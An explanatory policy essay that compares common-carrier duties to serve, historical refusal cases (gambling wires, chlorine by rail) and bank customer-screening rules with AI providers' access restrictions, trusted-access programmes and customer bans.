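# Duties to Serve Everyone and Safety Restrictions on AI Access

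## What a duty to serve requires and what AI safety asks of providers

A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, ferry or telephone company, that offers carriage or transmission to the public and must by law accept customers on reasonable, equal terms. It has two obligations. The duty to serve requires it to accept any customer who makes a reasonable request and pays. The nondiscrimination duty requires it to treat like customers alike in price, terms and quality. A railway that carries everybody's grain but charges one merchant double breaks only the nondiscrimination duty, while a telephone company that refuses to connect anyone in a remote valley breaks the duty to serve even though it treats the valley's residents alike.

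Companies that sell access to advanced AI models, by contrast, check the identity of some customers, train their models to decline dangerous requests, reserve certain capabilities for people they have vetted, and close the accounts of abusers. They do this because a model that helps a researcher can also help an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (Matt Huber and Holly Buck, Jacobin, 2025) opens with that finding and argues that the state should regulate AI as a utility, so people who want open access sometimes fear misuse too.

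A carrier must justify turning a customer away, whereas an AI company that guards a dangerous capability expects customers to justify their requests for it. An open-access mandate, a law imposing a duty to serve, a nondiscrimination duty or both on AI or cloud providers, would bring these practices into conflict unless its drafters found a way to combine them.

### Who counts as a common carrier

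Courts have never settled on one test for when a business has a duty to serve. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) traces the doctrine to two lines of cases. The older one concerned "public callings". A carrier or innkeeper who held himself out as ready to serve the public had to take whoever came because, courts said, travellers and shippers were vulnerable and easy to exploit. The later line concerned companies that had accepted a privilege only the state can grant, such as a legal monopoly or the power to take private land (eminent domain), and in return had to serve the public without discrimination. Railways met both tests, since they offered carriage to everyone and used eminent domain to build their lines.

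In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the US Supreme Court extended the second idea to any property that its owner devotes to a use in which the public has an interest. That describes almost every business, and the Court abandoned the test as unworkable in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Market power is another commonly proposed test. In *What's In a Name?* (2023), Yoo attributes it to a 1904 article by the legal scholar Bruce Wyman and finds no such requirement in English common law or nineteenth-century railway regulation. The only common-law test Yoo accepts is whether the company holds itself out as serving everyone without bargaining individually. Yoo therefore disagrees with Ray about state privileges, reading the cases as holding that a franchise or eminent domain power is not enough to make a company a carrier.

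The choice of test matters a good deal for AI. A large model provider that lets anyone with a payment card open an account looks like a business holding itself out to the public. But Ray's version of the older test also requires carrying people or physical goods, which such a provider does not do, and the provider has no obvious state franchise. A claim that it is a common carrier would probably fail immediately under Ray's account but would at least be considered under Yoo's.

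In *Deplatforming* (2023), a history of exclusion from American infrastructure, Sitaraman rejects the argument that a provider never offered to serve everyone if its terms of service reserve a right to refuse. Nineteenth-century carriers also had terms of service, and these removed neither the duty to serve nor the power to exclude. Courts have always allowed carriers some grounds for refusal. Common carrier status still matters because, as Ray points out, a person whom a common carrier wrongly turns away can sue for damages without any statute that grants the right.

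Civil-rights law, by contrast, forbids only certain reasons for refusing customers. A public accommodations statute, which covers businesses such as restaurants and theatres, lists forbidden grounds such as race or religion and leaves the owner free to refuse for other reasons. A restaurant may turn away a diner because the manager dislikes his shoes, but a carrier or an innkeeper needs a reason that a court will accept. The two bodies of law have also not always protected the same people. Sitaraman lists racial discrimination among the grounds on which American carriers and utilities once excluded customers, despite their duties to the public.

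Public accommodations law and common carriage may also differ in how they interact with the constitutional right to free speech. The Supreme Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that when a public accommodations law conflicts with the Constitution, the Constitution prevails. Whether common carriers have the same protection is unclear. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies remove users and posts, the majority did not mention common carriage. An AI company facing an open-access mandate might well argue that its model's answers are its own speech, and that argument would face the same uncertainty.

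### Where a provider can grant or withhold access

Policy analysts usually divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) and *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) both use this scheme. For questions of access, it helps to split the model layer into hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor use and cut it off. People can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission.

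| Layer | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer, the quantity, the delivery address; little after that | A sale |
| Cloud computing | The account holder, the payments, how much computing power the account uses and for how long; ordinarily not the content of the work | An account or a server |
| Hosted model | Each prompt and answer, and the account behind them | A single answer, a capability or an account |
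| Application | The end user, the files and the task | A feature or a user |
| Open-weight model | Nothing after the download, unless the developer also hosts the model | Later releases; breaches of the licence, through the courts |

The hosted-model provider has the best view of how its model is used, but when a request arrives through someone else's application, it sees the application's account and may not know who the end user is. It can sometimes restrict that user anyway. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had curtailed its competitor xAI's use of Claude through the coding application Cursor, an Anthropic customer.

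Open-weight developers have given up the technical means of control, though some keep a legal one. Meta, for instance, requires some users of its Llama models to sign a licence agreement. A supplier at any of the lower layers can also withhold access by serving customers late, without refusing anyone. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had moved a startup down the queue for leading chips to supply a model developer it had partnered with.

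### Use restrictions and customer bans

A use restriction forbids a kind of request or activity, no matter who the customer is. A customer ban excludes a person or organisation from the whole service. An airline imposes a use restriction when it forbids smoking, and a customer ban when it permanently refuses to sell tickets to a particular passenger. Sitaraman also distinguishes excluding conduct from excluding an entity, and treats the stakes of entity bans as a separate lesson.

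Most use restrictions are fairly easy to reconcile with carrier law because they apply to every customer and leave the rest of the service available. If a model refuses to write ransomware for anyone, a customer who asked for it can still use the model for bookkeeping. Banning that customer takes away the bookkeeping too, and it relies on a judgement about the customer that may be mistaken or have an ulterior motive.

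A hosted-model provider can see individual tasks, so it can block one answer and allow the next, while a chip seller or cloud company that cannot see them can do little except ban the customer. A court or regulator would therefore probably ask more of the hosted-model provider before accepting that it had to exclude someone altogether.

The distinction is less clear in two cases. A firm whose entire business is the restricted activity will experience a use restriction as a ban. Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, restrict a use for some people and permit it for others. Whether they are compatible with a nondiscrimination duty therefore depends on whether vetted and unvetted customers count as "like" customers.

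### Who owes a duty to serve in December 2026

In the United States, no AI developer or cloud company owes a general duty to serve. Like other private firms, these companies may choose their customers within the limits of contract, civil-rights and antitrust law. The Communications Act of 1934, the main federal statute on communications carriers, covers companies that transmit information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A language model returns something different from what the user sent, so on a plain reading it does not fit that description.

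Even broadband providers, which mostly move data, have escaped federal common-carrier duties. A federal appeals court held in January 2025 that they offer only an "information service", which the Federal Communications Commission may not regulate as common carriage, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that state net neutrality laws survived the ruling, and states remain one place where a duty to serve could begin for AI companies. In 2026, however, federal pressure was towards restricting access. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the administration's July go-ahead for a broad launch as formalising government approval of such releases.

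The European Union has come closer to a duty to serve with its Digital Markets Act, which imposes conduct rules on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, including app stores, browsers and search engines. None of these is a cloud service or a standalone AI model. The Commission saw no need to amend the Act, but it will assess whether some AI services fall under the existing category of virtual assistants.

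Cloud computing may join the list soon. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, a Reuters story of 30 November, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who expect a final decision within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply. The present duties limit self-preferencing and require interoperability and data portability, but they do not oblige a gatekeeper to accept every customer. The same two people mentioned further conditions for the cloud services but gave no details.

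Proposals go further than the law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has compared AI with electricity and water, and *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) starts from that remark to explain what utility regulation involves. Huber and Buck propose that the state force large AI systems to offer reasonable rates and access. *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, from Tech Policy Press, makes a similar case for the cloud infrastructure that AI runs on.

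Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute, the most developed text, is narrower. It would forbid a model provider to discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to model versions, and it would count the provider's own applications as customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue for the same principle in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Because this is a nondiscrimination duty, a provider that refused a whole category of work to everyone, including its own products, would probably comply.

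### A security firm and a hospital

Suppose a three-person security firm with no public record opens an account with the provider of a hosted model. It uploads the code of a program that hospitals use to manage patient records, and asks the model to find the flaws and write working code that exploits each one. The firm says a hospital hired it. The provider cannot see the contract, and a gang planning to hold the hospital to ransom could send the same request.

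Under a strict duty to serve with no safety exception, a provider must answer an unknown security firm that pays the posted price and asks for something the model does for other customers. If the model does this work for a famous security company, the nondiscrimination duty entitles the unknown firm to the same model at the same speed and price. The provider could avoid the duty only by refusing such work to everyone and persuading a court that it had never held itself out as offering it. Refusing everyone would keep the tool from honest testers as well as criminals.

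Under a safety policy, the outcome depends on what the answer would enable and what the firm can prove. The provider might describe the flaws and suggest repairs but withhold the attack code until the firm supplies its registration details and a letter from the hospital. It could then admit the firm to a trusted-access programme. It would have little reason to ban the firm for asking, since an honest tester would send the same request.

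If the provider also sells a security scanner, it has a commercial interest in keeping a competitor from building a better one on its model, regardless of the hospital's needs. Something similar happened to Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied on Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the startup less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude. A spokesperson mentioned the need to prioritise capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan, who describe the episode, add that Anthropic had a competing product, Claude Code.

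Neither explanation had anything to do with safety. A less candid provider could give the security firm a safety reason instead, and the firm would have trouble recognizing the pretext because it would see the same message either way. The provider's response to new facts would reveal the difference. A letter from the hospital ought to reassure a provider that is worried about misuse, but it would not sway one that is worried about competition. The reverse is true of a promise to stay out of the scanner business.

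Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bill targets refusals made for commercial reasons. They intend it to allow refusals made for safety, through exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates security risks, but its wording does not quite do this. Under the bill, nothing in the section shall "require" a provider to protect against malicious or illegal activity. This excuses a provider from guarding against misuse but does not give it a right to refuse anyone. The provider would instead have to argue that its refusal was reasonable, or that an unknown firm with no letter from the hospital is not "similarly situated" to a well-known firm that has one.

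## When common carriers may refuse dangerous goods and unlawful uses

The duty to serve was never absolute, so judges have been deciding which refusals are reasonable for more than three centuries. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), an English judge explained that an innkeeper had to receive all kinds of people until the house was full, and that a carrier had to take a package unless his horses were fully loaded.

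Sitaraman calls the law that grew out of such cases "reasonable deplatforming". It lets a carrier exclude a person, an object or a kind of conduct if the carrier has a good reason and follows a fair procedure. Sitaraman groups the accepted reasons into service provision, harms and social regulation. These reasons have changed little since the nineteenth century, and they recur in transport, communications, energy and banking.

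### The three families of reasons

Carriers and utilities may refuse customers who do not pay, customers they have no room for, and users who would spoil the service for everyone else. Massachusetts utilities, however, may not cut off the power or gas that heats a home between 15 November and 15 March, even if the customer has not paid. A carrier may also give a technical reason that is untrue. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways and pipelines, rejected a pipeline company's policy of accepting only large batches of oil. The company said that small batches would contaminate each other, but the Commission noted that the same interests controlled the pipeline and its biggest shipper.

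Some grounds for refusal concern harm to other users or to society at large. In 1835 Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice sitting in a lower court, heard the case of a steamboat company that had refused a passenger who wanted to solicit customers on board for his own carriage business. Story said the company could exclude people who broke its reasonable rules, and could refuse a known or suspected thief on the presumption that he had come to steal. Two years later another court let an innkeeper exclude a stagecoach driver who had often been in fights, without waiting for another fight. In extreme cases a carrier may have a duty to refuse. In 1939 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a jury could find the operator of a Boston streetcar negligent for letting a drunk passenger ride, after the passenger pushed a woman and broke her leg.

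The same reasoning applies to objects. Story wrote that a carrier could decline goods that would expose it to extraordinary danger, and Bruce Wyman's 1911 treatise on public service companies listed explosives among the things that railways could refuse. A carrier did not have to show that a particular box of explosives was likely to go off. Wyman wrote that carriers could also keep out bayonets, "cumbrous parcels" and animals.

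Social regulation is the most contested ground for refusing service. It includes refusing to carry goods the law forbids, such as liquor where it is banned, but also enforcing public morals and, for many decades, racial segregation. Sitaraman considers some social regulation inevitable and therefore dangerous, since a society's dominant prejudices will probably end up in its carriers' rules.

Wyman also listed reasons that courts would not accept. A carrier could not refuse people because it found them disagreeable, unmannerly, immoral or undesirable. In an 1899 English case, an innkeeper could not turn away a woman for wearing bloomers. In an 1880 case in federal court in Tennessee, a railway had ejected a Black woman from the ladies' car and later claimed that she was a courtesan. The judge told the jury that the railway had to carry "good, bad, and indifferent" passengers as long as they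 behaved properly on the journey. Sitaraman thinks race was the likely motive, since the railway's lawyers had first tried to argue that she belonged in a segregated car, although the company had no segregation policy.

Story's suspected thief and the supposed courtesan both had bad reputations, but a carrier could refuse only the suspected thief, whose reputation gave some reason to fear for other passengers' luggage. The supposed courtesan's reputation had nothing to do with the train. Whether a customer's reputation was related to the service became important when gamblers started to depend on telegraphs and telephones.

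### Gambling by wire

Bookmakers who took bets on distant races had to learn the results quickly, or customers who had already heard the winner could bet on it. Moses Annenberg made a fortune by selling them the results, and Time described rented wires as the "arteries" of his Nationwide News Service. After the federal prosecutor in Chicago warned the telegraph and telephone companies that he would hold them to account for knowingly aiding lawbreakers, they told Annenberg's companies they would withdraw service.

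Hamilton, a former Annenberg manager in Youngstown, Ohio, kept leasing wires from Western Union for what he described as a news business. In February 1940 the company gave him six days' notice that it would cut him off, and he sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio (*Hamilton v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, 1940). Sworn statements traced racing information from his office to eight or ten gambling places. Judge Wilkin did not decide whether the statements were true. He found it enough that Hamilton's use of the wires justified "an honest doubt" about whether it was legal. He added that Western Union would have had to stop serving an unlawful business even if its published terms had not said so. Wilkin accepted that supplying some of the information to newspapers was probably lawful, but he still allowed the company to cut off all of Hamilton's wires.

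New York's courts required more evidence in *Shillitani v. Valentine*. Police had removed Shillitani's telephone when they arrested him for bookmaking. After his acquittal, the telephone company would not put it back without police approval. In 1945 a trial judge ordered the company to restore the service, holding that it could not refuse a customer on mere suspicion, or because of bad character or illegal pursuits that had no connection with the telephone. Shillitani lost on appeal despite his acquittal, because the higher courts found that he had used the telephone for gambling. But in 1947 the state's highest court said that the police had no authority over telephone service. The company could ask for their advice, but it had to make its own decision on the facts.

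In *Andrews v. Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone Co.* (1949), a federal court in Washington, DC, held that the company had to prove the criminal use, a much stricter standard than an honest doubt. It also refused to enforce a term that let the company disconnect any customer whom a law enforcement agency accused. The rulings may differ partly because the customers asked for different things. Hamilton wanted a court order requiring Western Union to keep serving him during the case, and judges are reluctant to grant such orders to someone who seems to be breaking the law.

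The case for the higher bar is clearest in *Pike v. Southern Bell Telephone and Telegraph Co* (1955), a ruling by the Supreme Court of Alabama. In 1951 Eugene "Bull" Connor, the official in charge of Birmingham's police, ordered the telephone company to remove a list of telephones that he said people were using illegally. The entry for May Pike's business stated that Lewis Pike, apparently her husband, ran a "negro beer joint" and a lottery and had at least three court cases pending. Connor offered no evidence that anyone had used her telephone to commit a crime. The company disconnected it the day after writing to her. The court held that Connor had no power to give such an order, and that the company had to show that the telephone's actual use justified removing it. Three of the seven justices dissented, arguing that a company should be able to rely on what a responsible police official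 tells it.

The dissenters had a point, since a telephone company is poorly placed to investigate crime and could be sued if it guessed wrong. For gambling, Congress adopted something close to their solution in 1961. Under section 1084(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), if a law enforcement agency notifies a communications carrier in writing that someone is using or will use its facilities to transmit illegal gambling information, the carrier must end or refuse the service after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier is not liable for complying, and the customer can ask a court or agency to restore the service. The U.S. Code still contained this wording in July 2026.

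The federal procedure protects the carrier and leaves the customer to contest the decision, which can be costly for someone who mostly uses the service lawfully. California had its own rule, dating from 1948, which required telephone companies to disconnect a customer when they had reasonable cause to believe that the use was illegal. The California Public Utilities Commission (1966) heard from a barber who made 75 to 80 per cent of his appointments by telephone. The police had asked the company to disconnect him because, they said, someone was using his number to pass on racing information. He had paid a fine for a misdemeanour after his arrest, but he denied being a bookmaker. The California Public Utilities Commission (1965) describes a man who sold racing tips to club members and lost his entire business when the telephone company cut him off on the word of the police.

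An older case about the mail suggests a narrower remedy, which is to restrict unlawful uses rather than ban the customer. In 1897 the Postmaster General ordered a stop to all mail for a company and its officers, accusing the company of running an illegal lottery. A federal court in Kentucky agreed that Congress could keep fraudulent letters out of the mail. But it struck down the ban, holding that the government could not cut a person off from the mail altogether without due process of law. The Constitution bound the Post Office directly and would not bind a private carrier, but the court's reasoning about how much a total ban takes away applies to both.

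### Why railways must carry chlorine

Railways have tried to refuse chlorine, and regulators have made them carry it. Chlorine is a "toxic inhalation hazard", which means it can poison people who breathe it if a tank car leaks. Federal law requires railways to provide transport "on reasonable request", even for dangerous cargo. Trains move about 2.2 million cars of hazardous material a year, according to an industry estimate in Connecticut Public's *Emergency crews in CT get more insight into hazardous rail cargo* (2026).

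In early 2009 US Magnesium, a company in Utah, asked Union Pacific for rates to ship chlorine to customers in or near Houston and Dallas and to two places in Louisiana. Union Pacific declined to quote rates and asked the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, to rule on whether it had to provide them. According to the Board's notice in the Federal Register (2009), the journeys would have averaged 1,900 miles and passed through several large cities, two of which the government classed as high-threat urban areas. Union Pacific said that every destination had plenty of chlorine within 300 miles, and that the Louisiana plants could get it by rail from less than 70 miles away. It also claimed that other government agencies had asked it to look for ways to reduce such shipments.

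The Board ruled against Union Pacific in June. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) explains the reasoning. A railway must carry hazardous materials if the responsible agencies have issued comprehensive safety regulations for them, and a railway that wants stricter standards must prove that the existing ones are inadequate. Union Pacific had not shown that the nearer chlorine was available, and industry comments suggested it was not. It had also carried chlorine for the same customer to two of the four destinations within the previous two years. The Transportation Security Administration told the Board that the existing rules adequately reduced the risks of moving chlorine by rail. The Board declined to substitute its own judgement for that of the safety agencies.

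Union Pacific's argument about nearer supplies deserves more sympathy than it received. If a plant can buy the same chemical from 70 miles away, shipping it 1,900 miles through several cities puts many people at risk for little benefit. But if the Board had accepted that argument, it would have let a railway decide which producers could sell to which customers, and US Magnesium would have lost its Texas and Louisiana sales to closer competitors.

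A second case concerned whether a new railway could be exempt from the duty from the start. James Riffin and a partner applied to run about 800 feet of track in New Jersey on the condition that they would not carry toxic-inhalation cargo. They argued that insurance would cost too much, and Riffin added in court that common carriers had always been free to choose which goods they carried. The Board rejected the application, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013). The judges reasoned that comprehensive safety regulations can make a request to ship a dangerous cargo presumptively reasonable. The Board could treat new railways like existing ones, since the national network would develop gaps if each new railway chose its own cargo. A railway also had to meet its obligations even when doing so caused hardship.

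Riffin was partly right about the history, since carriers at common law could often choose which goods to carry. Congress and the regulators had taken much of that freedom away from railways, but no statute has done the same to AI companies. The *Riffin* ruling also depended on *Chevron*, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, though it said that earlier rulings based on it still stood. A new agency would now find it harder to impose a duty to carry by interpreting a vague statute.

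After railways lost the argument over whether they had to carry the cargo, they tried to change the terms. Union Pacific's published conditions required shippers of toxic-inhalation cargo to cover all the railway's liabilities except those arising from its own negligence or fault. The railway said it had been able to buy $1.2 billion of insurance in 2012, while a catastrophic leak in a large city could cost tens or hundreds of billions. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Order on TIH Liability Indemnification* (2013) reports that the Board rejected the terms as too broad because they could have made shippers pay for accidents unrelated to the toxic cargo and for smaller losses that the railway could itself insure against. The Board did not object to such clauses in principle.

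Ten years later, the railway CPKC was requiring these shippers to carry at least $100 million of liability insurance. When the chemical industry complained, the Surface Transportation Board replied only that it would keep monitoring the issue (Oberman, Hedlund and colleagues, 2023). Railways can also charge high rates. In a separate dispute between US Magnesium and Union Pacific, the Board set maximum chlorine rates at about three and a half times the railway's variable cost. Railways must therefore accept chlorine, but they keep some control over price and insurance.

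The regulators could require the railway to carry chlorine because the railway did not have to work out for itself how to do so safely. The Transportation Security Administration, the Department of Transportation and its railway safety agency had already written detailed rules, and the government had judged the risk acceptable for shipments that followed them. Explosives were much less regulated in Wyman's day, which helps to explain why a carrier could refuse them in 1911 but has to accept chlorine now.

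### What a carrier must know about its cargo

A carrier cannot refuse a dangerous parcel unless it knows, or at least suspects, what is inside. The leading American case is *Parrott v. Wells, Fargo & Co.* (1872), often called the Nitro-Glycerine Case. In 1866 the express company Wells Fargo carried a crate from New York to San Francisco. The crate was leaking what looked like ordinary oil, so employees took it to the company's offices and opened it with a mallet and chisel. It contained nitroglycerine, an explosive few people then knew about, and the blast killed several people and wrecked the building.

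The landlord sued, and the Supreme Court held that the company had not been negligent. A carrier did not have to know what was in a package unless something about it aroused suspicion. The Court added, relying on an English precedent, that a carrier had no general right to make every customer declare a package's contents. Similarly, Wyman thought a railway was not to blame for carrying illegal liquor if it had no reasonable grounds to know about it. The rule is sensible for a business that handles thousands of sealed boxes, but it also meant that nobody in San Francisco had to ask about the crate before it arrived.

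Congress dealt with this by placing the duty on the sender. In 1866 it required anyone who shipped nitroglycerine to pack it in a metal container and label it as dangerous. Modern railways depend on the same approach. Every train that carries hazardous material must have a document listing the contents of each hazardous car. Connecticut Public reports that the largest railways have had to provide it electronically since 2025, and that the requirement applies to smaller ones from June 2026.

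The paperwork listing a train's cargo can still be wrong or hard to reach. When a train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, firefighters did not know for more than half an hour what substances were involved. Federal inspections after the derailment found that errors in this paperwork were the most common defect.

Communications carriers know even less about what they carry. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court held that the government could keep lottery circulars out of the mail but needed a warrant to open sealed letters. Similarly, a telephone company should not listen to its customers' calls. The gambling cases therefore often began with a letter from the police, and much depended on whether the company could trust it.

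### How well the analogy fits AI

A hosted-model provider sees each request and writes the answer, so it cannot easily claim not to know what it is carrying. Some argue that this makes a duty to serve more practical for AI than for railways. Chlorine purifies drinking water and has also been used as a weapon, but regulators did not ask railways to decide which buyers deserved it. They wrote rules about tank cars, documents and security, and required railways to carry any shipment that complied. A legislature could treat working attack code similarly by defining the category, specifying what evidence customers must supply and what records providers must keep, and requiring providers to serve customers who meet the conditions. Trusted-access programmes already do some of this, but the companies write the conditions themselves.

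The analogy also has serious weaknesses. A model that refuses to write attack code prevents that particular code from existing, whereas a railway that refuses to carry chlorine from Utah only leaves the chlorine where it is. The provider is therefore more like a chemical manufacturer than a railway, and the duty to carry has never required a manufacturer to make something dangerous for a stranger.

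Dangerous AI answers are also harder to identify than dangerous goods. Chlorine is equally poisonous on every journey, and an inspector can test a sample, but the danger of a model's answer depends on what the customer already knows and plans to do with it. A customer can split a harmful project into several requests that look innocent, or send them to different providers. A list of forbidden answers would miss some of these requests and block many honest users.

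The two kinds of risk also arise at different times. Railway rules protect against leaks and attacks during a journey that both the sender and the buyer want to end safely. An AI provider has to worry about what the customer does with an answer after delivery, when the provider cannot take it back. The gambling cases are a closer match because they concerned customers who might misuse a service, but they also show the limits of waiting for proof. A telephone company that waits too long allows some more illegal bets, while an AI provider that waits for proof that someone is designing a biological weapon may be too late to prevent it.

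Carrier law can allow for this difference because it requires less evidence when the possible harm is greater. A federal statute lets an airline refuse any passenger it decides "is, or might be" a danger to safety, and Sitaraman notes that pilots need not investigate first. An AI provider could reasonably ask for the same freedom with requests that might help someone kill large numbers of people. It would have a weaker claim to that freedom for a request about lock-picking, and hardly any for closing a customer's account over one odd question.

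The chlorine rulings themselves would not help a customer force an AI provider to answer a request today. They apply where government agencies have written comprehensive safety rules for the cargo, and no comparable rules cover what an AI model may safely tell different people. A customer might cite the government's go-ahead for the release of a particular model, such as GPT-5.6. The provider could reply that the government had approved the model with its safeguards, and that the customer was asking for it without them.

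Even so, the old cases offer some guidance on how to handle the security firm that wants attack code for a hospital's software. Railways demand a list of contents for every hazardous shipment without accusing the shipper of anything, and the provider could likewise ask for the hospital's letter without accusing the firm. Under the reasoning in *Andrews* and *Pike*, the provider would need evidence of actual misuse before closing the firm's whole account.

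## What bank customer checks and fair-access rules show

American banks must screen their customers for signs of crime, and for several years regulators and legislators have also pressed them to stop turning lawful customers away. A bank is not a common carrier and may decline most applicants. The screening rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened after the September 2001 attacks, and they require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before or during service.

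### From opening an account to closing it

Suppose a small company in Minneapolis that sends money to Somalia for immigrant families asks a bank for an account. The bank must first establish who the customer is. It collects an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. A company must also name its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. Since 2018, a rule has defined these as anyone who holds 25 per cent or more, plus one person who runs the business. Five partners with equal shares would each hold only 20 per cent, so the bank would learn only the name of the person in charge.

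The government does little of this work for the bank. A 2021 law required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN has since ended that requirement for American companies, according to *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026).

The bank then rates the customer's risk based on what the account is for, how much money will pass through it and where the money will go. No statute sets a formula, but a business that takes in cash and wires it to Somalia will be rated high-risk even if its owners are honest. The bank uses the rating to decide how closely to watch the account.

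Monitoring software compares an account's activity with what the bank expected and flags anything odd, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash transactions. An employee reviews each alert. If the bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days. Banks file many reports because they can be punished for missing one and are protected from lawsuits over those they file. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that higher fines for missed reports can leave the police worse informed, because banks then report so much that serious cases are hard to find.

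Sanctions, by contrast, leave the bank no discretion. The Treasury publishes a list of people and organisations Americans may not deal with, and a bank must freeze their assets or block their payments. Sitaraman describes a second list, of parties with whom only certain transactions are prohibited. A bank that lets a forbidden payment through can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. In 2025 the maximum was the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction.

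Companies match names loosely because they fear missing someone on a sanctions list. The credit bureau TransUnion used to compare only first and last names when it checked people against the US sanctions list. Sergio Ramirez could not buy a car in his own name because the dealer saw an alert marking him as a possible match. His class action, which reached the Supreme Court in 2021, covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files.

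Banks decide when suspicion justifies closing an account. No general rule requires a bank to close an account after filing a suspicious-activity report, and the police sometimes ask a bank to keep one open so that they can trace the money. A bank can therefore report a suspicion without deciding whether the customer broke the law. The telephone companies in the gambling cases did not have that option.

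### Why the bank may not explain

The Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious-activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists, so the bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued in September with the banking regulators, explains that a warning could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the employees who file reports.

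The prohibition is narrower than many banks' behaviour suggests. It does not cover the facts behind the report, so a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties to suspicious payments, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud. The bank has not broken the rule even if a knowledgeable customer could guess from those facts that a report exists.

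Bank employees who say nothing risk a complaint, but they still have good reason to say as little as possible. According to National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications*, an employee who even implies that a suspicious activity report exists exposes the bank to penalties and may lose their job.

Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require banks to give explanations, not just permit them to. If banks had to give reasons to everyone except the customers they had reported, a missing explanation would reveal that the bank had reported them. The rule would work only if banks gave every customer the underlying facts, whether or not they had filed a report.

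### Why banks drop whole classes of customers

De-risking means dropping whole classes of customers to avoid compliance costs or penalties, without judging each customer individually. Ordinary arithmetic can lead a bank to do this. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Minneapolis company's account earns the bank $4,000 a year and needs $1,500 of extra monitoring, which leaves a profit of $2,500. Suppose also that each year the account has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a serious money-laundering case, which would cost the bank $10 million in fines, lawyers and system repairs.

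Expected loss = $10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $5,000 a year

The expected loss is twice the profit, so the bank closes the account. It would keep the account only if it put the chance of trouble below 1 in 4,000. Yet of every 2,000 companies like this one, 1,999 would cause no trouble that year. The bank could investigate them all to find the bad one, but if a proper investigation costs $3,000, that is more than the profit from each customer, so turning everyone away is cheaper.

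The bank closes the account partly because a mistaken closure costs it only the lost profit. If a law made it pay $3,000 to each innocent customer it dropped, closing the account would cost almost $3,000 on average. Keeping it would cost $2,500 (the expected loss minus the profit), so the bank would keep it. If the chance of a case were 1 in 1,000, keeping the account would cost $7,500 and the bank would still close it. A fairly small charge for wrongful exclusion can therefore protect low-risk customers without making the bank keep the most dangerous ones.

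Real fines are large enough to produce this effect. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers, and compliance costs are one thing that makes a small customer unprofitable. A large money transmitter brings in enough business to cover the bank's cost of monitoring it.

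### What the checks cost and what they catch

Bank account closures have affected money transmitters most directly. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, interviewed 12 companies that sent money from the United States to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts or banking relationships in the previous ten years, and nine had started moving some money outside the banking system, for example with cash couriers, where banks can't monitor it. The sample was small, but it included companies on the routes that worry governments most.

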